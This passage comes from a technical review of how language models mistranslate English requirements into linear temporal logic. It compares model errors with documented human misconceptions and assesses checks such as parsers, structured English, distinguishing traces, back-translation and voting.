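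Goel and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Errors became more alike as accuracy increased. Question difficulty did not seem to explain this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. If translation follows the same trend, newer models will make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common.

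Two studies from late 2026 allow a more direct comparison between models from the same family and models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better, using the RewardBench benchmark. Each item has only one wrong answer, so models that fail on the same item also give the same wrong answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and compared the direction and size of their errors.

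| Test | Measure | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | Agreement when both are wrong | 62% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | Agreement when both are wrong | 46%, or 54% with the same architecture | 40% |
| RewardBench | Correlation of errors | 0.40 (Gemini models) | 0.42 (leading commercial models) |

The Helm and HuggingFace figures are for models of average accuracy. Only the HuggingFace leaderboard, which includes many related open models, shows a sizeable family effect. In the estimation study, the errors in two answers from one model correlated at 0.91 on the main data set, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same developer's family than between models from different families.

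Errors may differ more between strong and weak models than between models from different companies. On RewardBench, the errors of a leading commercial model and an open-weight model correlated at only 0.07, but the study did not identify why. A weaker model also makes more errors of its own.

Models can agree very often when the questions have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Requirements 6 and 8 are a tiny sample, but they show the same pattern, with most models failing and one nearly always succeeding.

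None of these tests involved translation into LTL, and most offered a short list of possible answers. A model writing a formula can be wrong in an unlimited number of ways, so two models should produce exactly the same wrong formula less often.

The newest models with comparable translation results are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. We found no comparison of translation errors for models released since mid-2026. The closest evidence is the 2026 test of event order in stories, in which DeepSeek, GPT-6-Luna and Gemini tended to follow the order of narration, and Qwen did so less strongly. It is unknown whether this tendency produces the same wrong formulas.

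### A measurement that would settle the question

A direct test would give the same sentences and propositions to at least two models from each of several developers, and sample each model several times. Spot could then group all the models' wrong formulas by meaning. For each pair of models, the result would be the share of the sentences both got wrong on which their formulas fall into the same group.

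This share is useful only in comparison. Two samples from one model show how much agreement to expect when only the random sampling differs. Comparing pairs of models from the same developer with pairs from different developers would then show whether family matters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing combinations of programs from one model with combinations from several, across twelve models and 224 problems.

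The test would need several precautions:

- Experts should check every sentence and list its acceptable readings before any model sees it. Checking only the sentences that all models fail would distort the overlap.
- Models should be of similar accuracy, or the analysis should adjust for it, since accuracy affects agreement.
- The baseline should reflect how tempting each misreading is, not how often random formulas would match.
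- The prompt should vary. Bayat and colleagues' prompt translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" without a G in front. Models from every developer might copy that pattern, and their agreement would then come from the prompt.

An equivalence check would still miss cases like the two versions of requirement 6, where models make the same mistake in formulas with different meanings. *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs* (Killich, Vehlken and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could help find these cases. It represents a mistake as a rule for repairing a formula, such as swapping the two sides of an implication, and a program checks which wrong formulas the rule corrects. If one rule repairs the outputs of two models, the models probably made the same structural mistake. The method was developed for students' work,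 and its rules explained 84% of the errors in propositional logic but only 36% of those in CTL, a temporal logic.

Fifteen requirements are far too few for such a test. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a difference between, say, 25% agreement across developers and 35% within a developer would take roughly 330 sentences that both models got wrong for each comparison. Bayat and colleagues' benchmark is large enough. If Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed independently, they would both fail on about 700 of its 5,900 sentences, and the actual number should be higher because some sentences are harder than others. The five models have already translated every sentence, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, come from the same developer, so comparing the models' wrong formulas would give a first answer without new translations.

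## Human errors in the same task, and what they suggest about the causes

People also write wrong LTL formulas for short English sentences, even when they know the logic, and some of their mistakes resemble the models'. Models may have learned these errors from people, but both could also make them independently because the same parts of the task are hard for both.

### Students and researchers

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students on a US university logic course and researchers who already knew some LTL. They asked participants to write formulas for English sentences, describe formulas in English, and decide whether traces satisfied formulas.

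| Round | Participants | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 90 students | not reported | not reported |
| 2 (2021) | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 3 (2021) | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 4 (2022) | 11 students | 47% | 24% |

In the first round, students wrote questions for each other, and later rounds reused those that exposed the most errors. The error rates therefore apply to sentences chosen for their difficulty. The 28% figure for researchers comes from only 58 formulas, two from each person. In Round 4, students explained their reasoning aloud, which helped separate slips from misunderstandings.

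### The main misconceptions

Two coders labeled the incorrect formulas by type of error, and a formula could have several labels. The table gives examples of the main types, where r, b and g stand for a red, blue and green light. The counts combine Rounds 2 to 4.

| Label | Count | Intended | Wrong | Separating trace | Intended | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit G | 64 | G(r → F b) | r → F b | {}, {r}, {}, … | false | true |
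| Other Implicit | 42 | ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | {r}, {r}, {}, … | false | true |
| Bad State Quantification | 25 | r U b | (G r) U b | {r}, {b}, {}, … | true | false |
| Bad State Index | 17 | r U (b ∧ F g) | (r U b) ∧ F g | {r, g}, {b}, {}, … | false | true |
| Implicit F | 13 | F r | r | {}, {r}, {}, … | true | false |
| Exclusive U | 0 | r U (¬r ∧ b) | r U b | {r}, {r, b}, {}, … | false | true |

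Leaving out "always" was the most common error. The Other Implicit example translates "the red light is on in exactly one state". The person who wrote the formula seems to have expected F ("eventually") to refer to the first red state, but it can also refer to a later one.

People made more mistakes reading "until" than writing it. About half of the Round 2 students thought r U b could hold even if b never happened, a misconception labelled Weak U, but only two written formulas in the whole study received that label. Exclusive U, the belief that r must stop when b starts, appeared only when people interpreted formulas. Participants did make other mistakes when writing the operator, such as (G r) U ¬r. This formula is true whenever r is false at the first step, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable.

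Two other labels are relevant to the comparison with models. Bad Prop (17 formulas) includes writing "and" instead of "if". Reasonable Variant (19 formulas) covers defensible readings, such as taking "blue will turn on" to mean that blue must be off first.

### The follow-up on finite traces

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues reported five more surveys, three of which compared LTL with LTLf, a version of the logic for traces that end. UK students who had studied both logics got 21% to 25% of the formulas wrong. The error rate was 34% at a research symposium, where some people answered in a hurry, and 63% to 66% among US students new to LTL.

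Finite traces also caused errors. On a trace with only one state, ¬X b is true because there is no next state, but some participants thought it required a second state without b. Others wrote F G g in ordinary LTL for "green is on in the final state", although an infinite trace has no final state.

The follow-up also refined the catalogue for ordinary LTL. The "exactly one state" error got its own label, Implicit Prefix, after 14 people made it. Beginners tended to spread X over several steps. For "red cannot stay on for three states in a row", 11 responses had the form G ¬X X X r, which forbids red at every step from the fourth onwards. The correct formula is G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r).

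The errors rank similarly in later data from an online tutor. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports 530 wrong answers out of 2,261, of which 29% were Implicit G and 24% Other Implicit. But the tutor builds its wrong options from the known misconceptions and selects questions that target each learner's weaknesses, so the similar ranking is not independent confirmation.

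### Human and model errors side by side

The last column of this table records only whether studies have reported an error in each group.

| Error | People | Models | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" missing | the most common error | a GPT 5.2 formula | both |
| "Eventually" missing | 13 formulas | GPT-4o | both |
| Operator with the wrong scope | (r U b) ∧ F g for r U (b ∧ F g) | a leading error in two studies | both |
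| "And" for "if" | yes | Codex | both |
| Part of the sentence lost | F r for "exactly one state" | 32 of 450 formulas | both |
| State read as a change | "blue will turn on" | GPT-5.4, "surges past" | both |
| Until confused with weak until | mostly when reading | Flan-T5 system | both |
| Earlier states left unconstrained in "exactly one state" | 14 people in the follow-up | no named model | people only |
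| "Until" thought to end the first condition | when interpreting formulas | none | people only |
| One "next" spread over several steps | beginners | none | people only |
| Exception moved into the antecedent | none | GPT 5-mini and others | models only |
| Badly formed proposition | propositions supplied | 29 of 450 formulas | models only |
| Past operators confused | not tested | older GPT, Gemini and Claude models | models only |

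In Ye and colleagues' GPT-5.4 example, the model translated "if the current surges past 75 amperes" as requiring the current to rise across the threshold, while the reference only required it to be above 75. They count this as an error, although it would probably have been considered a reasonable variant in the human study.

Most of the "only" entries reflect what the researchers tested. The human surveys had no past operators and supplied the propositions, so participants had little chance to make two of the model errors. Nobody seems to have checked models systematically for the three human errors. Slides in *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) pair "exactly one state" with the wrong formula r ∧ F G ¬r when discussing language models, but it is unclear from the slides whether a model wrote it.

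The frequencies can't be compared either. Missing "always" is the most common error in the human data, but Newcomb and Ochoa count 18 missing temporal operators without saying which ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 50% on sentences from *Little Tricky Logic* and the students scored 53%, but the model and the students translated different sets of sentences.

A proper comparison would give people and models the same sentences and classify all the wrong formulas using the same categories. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) made this kind of comparison for grid puzzles, using seven error categories. The models made a human-like mix of errors, but the order of the material affected them less consistently than it affected people.

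For LTL, the tutor's rules could automate much of the sorting. Each rule turns a correct formula into one with a known misconception. For example, they turn G(r → F b) into r → F b (Implicit G), G(r → b) (Implicit F) and F(r → F b) (Bad State Quantification). Spot could then test whether a model's output is equivalent to one of these formulas. The rule for Weak U would not work, because it changes r U b to the equivalent (r U b) ∧ F b.

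### English that leaves scope and time unmarked

One explanation for shared errors is that English leaves out information that LTL requires. "The door will open when you approach" can describe a single occasion or a general rule, and only the general rule needs G. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reexamined the human errors from Rounds 3 and 4 and found that such features of English could explain 12 of 15 mistakes by researchers and 12 of 25 by students. In 18 of these 24 mistakes, people confused a general rule with a single occasion, usually with "always" missing.

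"And" can also imply an order, as in "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset". One researcher translated "exactly one state" as ¬r U (r ∧ G ¬r). No trace satisfies this formula, because it requires red to be on and off at the same step. It would be correct if "and" meant "and then", which LTL expresses here with an X before the G.

This is suggestive, but Gordon was the only coder and looked for linguistic explanations without testing competing ones. Two results from the original study also count against English being the whole explanation. After Greenman and colleagues clarified some of the wording following Round 2, reasonable variants fell from 18 of 285 student answers to none of 55 in Round 4, but the students' overall error rate stayed at 47%. In a task that started from a formula rather than an English sentence, people also described r → X X X r as if it had a G in front.

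There is less evidence about models. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT for every reading of five ambiguous sentences. Eleven of its 14 formulas matched a legitimate reading, and the main fault in the other three was attaching a condition at the wrong time. The test had no unambiguous versions for comparison, so it can't show that ambiguity caused the faults.

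A better experiment would pair each ordinary sentence with an explicit one that has the same formula, such as "at every step, if the red light is on, then the blue light is on at that step or later". If the errors occur because ordinary English leaves the timing unstated, the explicit versions should remove most of them. Bayat and colleagues already have literal and paraphrased sentences for each formula, so scoring the two groups separately would be an easy first test.

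### Mistakes in the training text

Models learn from text written by people, and some of that text contains wrong formulas. Greenman and colleagues found the "exactly one state" misconception about F in a published robotics paper and in several talks. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, call it "highly plausible" that a model trained on people who make such errors would repeat them. They did not test this. Their LTL experiment used the earlier participants' formulas in place of a model's output.

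This explanation could still hold even though scope errors remained the main problem for Quansah and Bonnah's translation system after extensive training on requirements paired with specifications. The model had already learned from other text, including about five billion tokens of technical documents, which may have contained mistakes. The final stage of training also rewarded formulas for being well formed, satisfiable and not true of every trace. A formula with the wrong scope usually passes all three tests, so this reward did little to discourage scope errors.

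A direct test would be to train two copies of a small model on the same text, but correct the wrong formulas for one copy. If those formulas contribute to the model's errors, the copy trained on the corrected text should make fewer of the same errors on new sentences. The English, the prompt and the complexity of the formulas would be identical for both copies, so they could not explain the difference. Searching an open training corpus for wrong formulas would be easier, but finding some would only show that a model could have learned from them.

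### Example prompts

Examples in a prompt can change a translation. As described earlier, Andresel and colleagues changed the formula in one example, and Qwen2.5-14B's answer changed with it. Across the models they tested, the meaning of the translations tended to improve most in settings that combined relevant examples with a constraint on syntax. Researchers who reuse a faulty prompt could also spread one error across several models.

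Examples can't be the only cause, because models also fail without them. GPT-4o omitted "eventually" from an aerospace formula when Ma and colleagues gave it a request with no examples. Adding examples raised success by only 0.4 to 4 percentage points in tests by Bayat and colleagues.

The explanation that models copy errors from the examples they are given is the easiest to test. Researchers could have models translate the same sentences with no examples, with correct examples, and with examples that contain one known error, such as a missing G. If the explanation is right, that error should become more common only in the third condition.

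### Nested structure

Complicated formulas may be hard for any translator. All five models that Bayat and colleagues tested did worse on more complex formulas, but complexity left much of the variation unexplained.

Danso and colleagues saw the same pattern when models judged traces, a task with no English sentence to misread. Notation also affected the results. Models correctly accepted 56% of satisfying traces with the minimal prompt and 78% with the Python prompt, although changing a formula's notation does not change its nesting. Some of this gain may come from testing different models with each prompt.

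Nesting explains little about the simplest errors. For example, Codex wrote G(a ∧ b) instead of G(a → b), and both formulas have a temporal depth of one. People also made many errors on formulas with only two or three temporal operators.

To isolate the effect of nesting, researchers could compare formulas with the same operators and propositions, such as F p ∧ F q and F(p ∧ F q). They would need to present each formula as an indented outline rather than in English, so that the scope is clear. If the nested version still causes more errors, ambiguous English can't be the reason.

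The causes may also interact. An English sentence may be ambiguous about scope, and an example in the prompt may then determine which reading the model translates. Varying wording, examples and nesting in the same experiment would reveal such interactions.

### Test questions in the training data

Danso and colleagues took their main test set from *Little Tricky Logic*, whose questions and data have been public since 2022. They did not check whether the models had seen this material. Memorising the correct formulas would inflate a model's score, so they describe their results as an upper bound on ability.

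Contamination could also lower scores, because the public data include the participants' wrong formulas. *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) made the follow-up's responses public in July 2024. A model that learned a sentence together with a wrong formula might reproduce that formula, and would then appear to share a human misconception when it had only copied a participant's answer.

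Danso and colleagues found almost the same accuracy on these sentences (23.9%) as on textbook ones (24.8%). This doesn't rule out contamination, because models may have seen the textbooks too. A fairer test would use new sentences with the same structure but different wording and propositions. A large drop in accuracy on the new sentences would be evidence that memorised answers had raised the original scores. If the models made fewer human-like errors on them, the original resemblance to human errors probably came partly from the test data.

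## Which checks catch which errors

Wording, prompt examples and nested structure may all contribute to wrong translations, so no single change to the model or the prompt is likely to prevent every error. Engineers also need to check the formula. Which errors a check can expose depends on what it compares the formula with, such as a grammar, a system design or a person's intention.

GPT 5-mini's formula for the manual override requirement is a useful test case:

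G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

As before, a stands for automatic selection, e for EMCON, h for HERO and p for permission to override. The formula never forbids override during EMCON or HERO.

### Grammars and parsers

A parser rejects formulas that break the rules of the notation. Constrained decoding applies the same rules while the model is writing, by blocking any token (a small piece of text) that could not continue a valid formula. GPT 5-mini's formula is well formed, so neither method would catch it.

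Andresel and colleagues measured the effect of these methods in March 2026. They ran their tool, LTLGuard, on 70 sentences with four small open models and switched its components on and off. Each cell gives the percentage of valid formulas, then the percentage with the right meaning, both rounded.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-Mini-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 96 / 69 | 51 / 31 | 10 / 7 | 47 / 24 |
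| Grammar in the prompt | 57 / 34 | 17 / 6 | 6 / 1 | 36 / 11 |
| Grammar and constrained decoding | 97 / 50 | 86 / 27 | 16 / 6 | 56 / 16 |
| The same, plus parser feedback | 99 / 53 | 86 / 29 | 43 / 7 | 66 / 13 |
| The same, plus retrieved examples | 99 / 74 | 93 / 57 | 93 / 39 | 93 / 36 |
| The same, without the grammar in the prompt | 97 / 79 | 93 / 64 | 79 / 40 | 91 / 64 |

Valid syntax does little to guarantee that a formula is correct. When Mistral-7B was given parser feedback, its share of valid formulas rose by 27 percentage points, but its share of correct ones rose by only 1.4 points, or one sentence out of 70.

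With the grammar and constrained decoding together, all four models produced more valid formulas than with neither, but fewer correct ones. The grammar text probably caused the drop in correctness, since every model became less accurate when it was added to the prompt and more accurate when it was removed from the full system. When the grammar was already in the prompt, constrained decoding improved both validity and accuracy. LTLGuard's gains in semantic accuracy came mainly from the retrieved examples.

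Language models are poor substitutes for a parser. When Danso and colleagues gave five older models a full grammar, the models still accepted 14.7% of malformed formulas on average. GPT-4o accepted almost no malformed formulas but rejected about two thirds of the valid ones.

### Formulas as Python syntax trees

Danso and colleagues report that accuracy improved greatly when they asked for the formula as a Python syntax tree, which rules out lost parentheses. Their averages support this, but the Python and text averages cover different sets of models. The Python average includes Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did well and were not tested with the text prompts, and leaves out GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did badly with the text prompts.

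Only two models had all three prompts. Their columns below exclude outputs that NuSMV could not compare with the reference.

| Prompt | Published average, all models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 31.9% | 43% | 49% |
| Detailed text | 32.1% | 57% | 45% |
| Python | 46.2% | 63% | 47% |

Claude clearly improved, but most of its gain came from the detailed text prompt. Gemini did slightly worse with Python than with the minimal prompt. The data-processing problems described earlier affect both models, so small differences mean little.

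A model can understand what the operators do and still mistranslate requirements. With the Python prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether a trace satisfied a formula at least 98% of the time, but only about 61% of its comparable translations were right. It may have judged the traces by running the evaluation program in the prompt, which can apply a formula to a trace but can't determine whether the formula matches the English.

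### Translating into structured English first

ARTEMIS, the tool that Mendoza and colleagues presented in April 2026, doesn't ask the model for LTL. The model instead fills in the fields of a structured language such as FRETish, and a program converts the result into a formula. One of their examples, about an aircraft autopilot, becomes:

while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup

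The "while" field specifies when the requirement applies, "upon" gives the trigger, and "at next point" gives the timing of the response. The symbols "!" and "&" mean "not" and "and". Because the fields have a fixed order and meaning, the program can place the temporal operators and parentheses. This prevents many scope errors, but the model can still choose the wrong field, for example by confusing "upon limit", the moment when the limit is first exceeded, with "whenever limit", every time it is exceeded.

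The researchers compared ARTEMIS with several other prompting methods, most of which have the model write LTL directly. A method succeeded if any of its ten attempts matched a reading on the experts' lists. The table shows ARTEMIS's success rate divided by that of the best alternative.

| Benchmark | Requirements | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
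| Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Indoor positioning system | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| Aircraft control | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Mixed engineering requirements | 14 | 1.08 | 1 |

The advantage was larger for complicated formulas. On the 89 ventilator requirements with the longest formulas, ARTEMIS succeeded more than three times as often as the best alternative with either model. ARTEMIS also outperformed an alternative that gave the model a list of every LTL pattern the structured language can express, so its advantage doesn't come only from having fewer patterns to choose from.

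The comparison gives ARTEMIS an advantage because, for each benchmark, ARTEMIS used the same structured language as the experts. The gain might be smaller for requirements that don't fit these languages.

Quansah and Bonnah's results are separate evidence that an intermediate language helps. Their Flan-T5 model writes phrases such as "always, if p, then eventually q", and a program turns them into LTL. When they had the model write LTL directly, the share of correct formulas fell from 27.8% to 16.7%. Some of the fall may be because they did not use constrained decoding with direct LTL. Removing only constrained decoding reduced the share to 25.3%.

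ARTEMIS also checks for lost clauses, the most common fault in the 450 hand-graded formulas. It divides the requirement into pieces, much as nl2spec does with its editable sub-translations, and asks the user to confirm that nothing is missing. In a published example, the pieces omit the words "when the pilot is not in control", so the user rejects them. The researchers consider the effort negligible, but they did not measure how often people would notice an omission.

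### The limits of resampling

An engineer can also ask for more translations and hope that one is right. To see how many this takes, Mendoza and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate up to 1,000 candidates in structured English, stopping when one was plausible. Each prompt listed the earlier candidates and asked for different ones.

For 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%), none of the 1,000 candidates was plausible. Another requirement needed 994 candidates to produce a plausible one. The expert lists may have omitted some reasonable readings, but the result suggests that some misreadings are persistent, not just bad luck in sampling. Even when resampling produces the right formula, someone has to find it among hundreds of wrong ones.

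### Asking about a trace

A distinguishing trace is one that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid. Suppose the candidates for the override requirement are GPT 5-mini's formula, A, and the repaired formula, B:

- A: G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)
- B: G(a → (p ↔ ¬(e ∨ h)))

A model checker can find a trace that distinguishes formula A from formula B by searching for one that satisfies (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B). One such trace is {a, e, p}, {a, e, p}, …. The tool presents this trace to the user as a plain-English question about whether override may remain permitted while automatic selection and EMCON are both active, so the user doesn't have to read either formula. If the user says no, the tool discards A because A allows this trace. If the user says yes, it discards B.

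A trace chosen to separate one pair of candidates may eliminate only one of them, so narrowing n candidates to one could require n − 1 questions. ARTEMIS instead looks for a trace that about half of the candidates allow, so that either answer removes about half. This takes about log₂ n questions, which for 1,000 candidates is about 10 instead of up to 999. In one of the paper's examples, ARTEMIS narrows nine candidates to one in three questions.

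Sometimes no trace divides the candidates evenly. For example, if each trace satisfies at most one candidate, a "no" eliminates at most one.

In the experiment by Mendoza and colleagues, ARTEMIS needed at most 11 traces per requirement, while an earlier tool, LTLTalk, needed up to 93. On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces. Its questions were also simple because each covered one piece of the requirement, with an average of 3.33 variables per trace.

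In this test, a program answered the questions in place of people. It used an expert's formula, so its answers were always consistent with that formula. Real users will make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can eliminate the right formula. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting 11 in a row right is 57%.

The researchers also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so every set contained at least one plausible formula. Without one, the method can only choose the best of the wrong formulas. For example, suppose the only candidates are GPT 5-mini's formula and the same formula without X. A distinguishing trace will determine when permission has to begin, but neither formula forbids override during EMCON.

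### Satisfiability, vacuity and injected faults

Quansah and Bonnah use Spot to filter out formulas that are contradictory, meaning no trace satisfies them, and formulas that are true of every trace. They report that 8.7% of their system's wrong outputs failed to parse, 12.3% were contradictory and 7.4% were true of every trace. The filter therefore caught 28.4% of the errors. Most of the other 71.6% were scope errors or confusions between operators.

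Even 28.4% may be too high. Pass rates elsewhere in the paper imply that the filter rejected 13.8% of all outputs, which would be at most 19% of the errors. Only about a third of the formulas that passed were equivalent to the reference. GPT 5-mini's override formula would also pass, since some traces satisfy it and others don't.

The same tests were more valuable during training. Without a training stage that rewarded the system for producing formulas that passed them, its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 18.2%. Repairing rejected outputs was less effective, as only 18.4% of repaired formulas had the right meaning, compared with 29.1% of those that needed no repair.

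Satisfiability checks can reveal more when applied to several requirements together. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three requirements that conflict: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. LTLGuard translated the second as G ¬request, "there is never a request", instead of G ¬granted. The solver reported a contradiction, as it would have for a correct translation. However, the conflicting formulas reveal the error, because G ¬request alone contradicts the third requirement, F request, while the original conflict needs all three requirements. Without the third requirement, the wrong translation would have passed the check.

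For two other wordings, LTLGuard translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is satisfiable, so this check would miss the conflict between the requirements.

A vacuity check also needs a system. It can flag the override formula if the system always permits override, but it may miss the problem if the system withdraws permission late. Fault injection is a stronger test. A correct design satisfies the version of GPT 5-mini's formula without X. If an engineer changes the design to permit override at all times, the formula still holds, so it is too weak to detect this fault.

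In the hardware experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, GPT 5.4 had to revise its assertions if they detected fewer than 85% of the usable injected faults. An undetected fault doesn't always indicate a weak assertion, because some of the faults changed only delay annotations or inactive code, which the verification tool ignores. The method also assumes that the original design is correct. An assertion that matches a wrong design can detect many injected faults and still contradict the requirement.

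When a check fails, the engineer has to understand the resulting trace, and a model's explanation may be inaccurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight failures in the same study. It named the right signals every time but the right clock cycle only four times. With a better prompt it explained six correctly, and the other two needed specific hints.

### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation turns the formula into an English sentence that a person can compare with the original requirement. Bayat and colleagues generate this sentence with fixed rules, such as "always … holds" for G and "… holds until … holds" for U. The user must confirm the sentence before the tool builds a controller. A language model adds an explanation, but only to help the user understand the sentence.

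Back-translation by fixed rules can't silently correct a wrong formula, but it can bring back the ambiguity of English. "Always a holds until b holds" could describe either G(a U b) or (G a) U b. Quansah and Bonnah's published phrasebook also gives "if p, then q until r" for both p → (q U r) and (p → q) U r. Their software probably keeps parentheses, since its repair step can insert missing ones. A back-translation needs parentheses or indentation to expose scope errors reliably.

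A model can write a more natural sentence but may describe what the formula should mean instead of what it does mean. *FOL-Proof* (2026) guards against this in first-order logic, a different formal language, with a prompt instruction to describe the formula as written and not repair it.

Some systems also translate the new English sentence into a second formula. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) compares the two formulas and treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. Codex's mistranslation of "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as G(a ∧ b) shows why. The table gives three hypothetical outcomes, not recorded outputs.

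| Back-translation of G(a ∧ b) | Second formula | Do the formulas agree? | Do the sentences agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b hold at every step" | G(a ∧ b) | yes | no |
| "whenever a holds, b holds as well" | G(a → b) | no | yes |
| "whenever a holds, b holds as well" | G(a ∧ b) | yes | yes |

In the first row, the back-translation is accurate, so comparing the sentences reveals the error. In the second, the model corrects the error when it translates the formula back into English, so only comparing the formulas reveals it. In the last row, the model makes the same mistake in both directions, and neither comparison reveals it. A disagreement doesn't prove that the first formula is wrong, because a later translation could have introduced the error. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* therefore uses a model to identify which step failed.

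The comparison can also be too crude. *VeriTrans* (2026) scores the two sentences by the words they share and acknowledges that this doesn't test whether the formula matches the requirement. "The door opens if the code is correct" and "the door opens only if the code is correct" differ by one word, so they would score highly despite their different meanings.

*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a model to score the back-translation on its logic, temporal meaning and time limits, and withholds formulas that score too low. In one rejected example, the logic scored 95 but the time limits only 40. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which concerns program assertions, instead checks that each clause in one version has a counterpart in the other. That should help catch lost clauses, though the paper warns that round-trip translation does not always reliably show whether the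 first translation was correct.

### Review by the same model or another one

The simplest form of model review is to ask a model to revise its own answer. In the security test by Danso and colleagues, one revision raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 53.1% to 59.4% when propositions were supplied and lowered it from 47.2% to 40.0% when they were not. These changes involve only a few formulas, apparently from 17 to 19 correct out of 32 in the first case, and from 17 out of 36 to 14 out of 35 in the second.

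In the researchers' larger experiment, self-revision raised the accuracy of future-time translations in five of 14 combinations of older models and prompts and lowered it in the other nine. Of all the formulas that NuSMV could compare, 48% were correct without revision and 46% with it. These results conflict with the researchers' conclusion that self-revision brings moderate improvement. The models revised without any new information, such as a counterexample, that could have helped them detect a misreading.

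A model from another developer might notice more errors, but there appears to be no published test in which one model family reviews another's LTL formulas against the English. The nearest example is *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which uses a related logic for describing what groups of agents can achieve. In it, a model judges whether a translation preserves the meaning of a reference formula. An engineer with a new requirement has no reference formula, so the result doesn't show how well a model would review a translation in practice.

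Voting among models also seems untested for LTL. Its value depends on how hard the sentence is and whether the models share errors. If three independent models each have a chance q of being right, the chance that at least two are right is

3q²(1 − q) + q³

When each translation has a 70% chance of being correct (q = 0.7), voting raises the chance of a correct result to 78%. But only 5 of the 30 translations of the override requirement were correct. At that rate (q = 1/6), the chance that voting gives the right formula falls to 7%, less than half that of a single translation. The right formula could still win with fewer votes if the wrong formulas all differed, but models that share a misreading would outvote it.

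Comparing two models' formulas is more useful for flagging sentences that need review. In the earlier hypothetical example, two models were both right on 60 of 100 sentences and both wrong on 20. If 5 of those 20 pairs of wrong formulas are equivalent, the comparison flags 35 sentences and accepts 65, of which 5 are wrong. The error rate among accepted formulas is about 8%, compared with 30% for either model alone. If all 20 pairs are equivalent, 20 of the 80 accepted formulas are wrong, so the error rate falls only to 25%.

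Agreement between one model's translations is weaker evidence. Without LTLGuard's other components, Qwen2.5-14B translated both "every message is eventually delivered" and "every message will sooner or later be delivered" as G F delivered. The formula requires deliveries to continue forever, even if nobody sends a message.

When two models translate a requirement into formulas that aren't equivalent, a tool can find a trace that satisfies only one of them and ask the user whether the requirement allows it. The user's answer adds information about the requirement's intended meaning, which another vote would not.

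### Checks and error types

No study has tested all these methods on the same formulas, so the table combines results from separate studies with what each method can detect in principle. "Some" means that success depends on the system, the other candidates or the reviewer. "Missing prohibition" refers to errors like the one in GPT 5-mini's override formula.

| Method | Malformed | Contradictory or always true | Wrong scope | Missing prohibition | Lost clause | Wrong proposition |
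|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or constrained decoding | yes | no | no | no | no | only names not on a list |
| Python syntax tree | some | no | only lost parentheses | no | no | no |
| Structured English | some | some | some | some | no | no |
| User confirms the pieces | no | no | no | no | yes, if the user notices | no |
| Satisfiability filter | no | yes | few | no | no | few |
| Vacuity check on a system | no | yes | some | some | no | some |
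| Injected faults in a correct system | no | yes | some | some | some | some |
| Distinguishing traces | no | some | if another candidate is right | if another candidate is right | if another candidate is right | some |
| Back-translation by fixed rules | no | some | if the grouping is visible | some | some | some |
| Back-translation by a model | no | some | some | some | some | some |
| Self-revision | some | some | little evidence of benefit | little evidence of benefit | little evidence of benefit | little evidence of benefit |
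| Comparison with another model | some | some | unless both share the error | unless both share the error | unless both share the error | unless both share the error |
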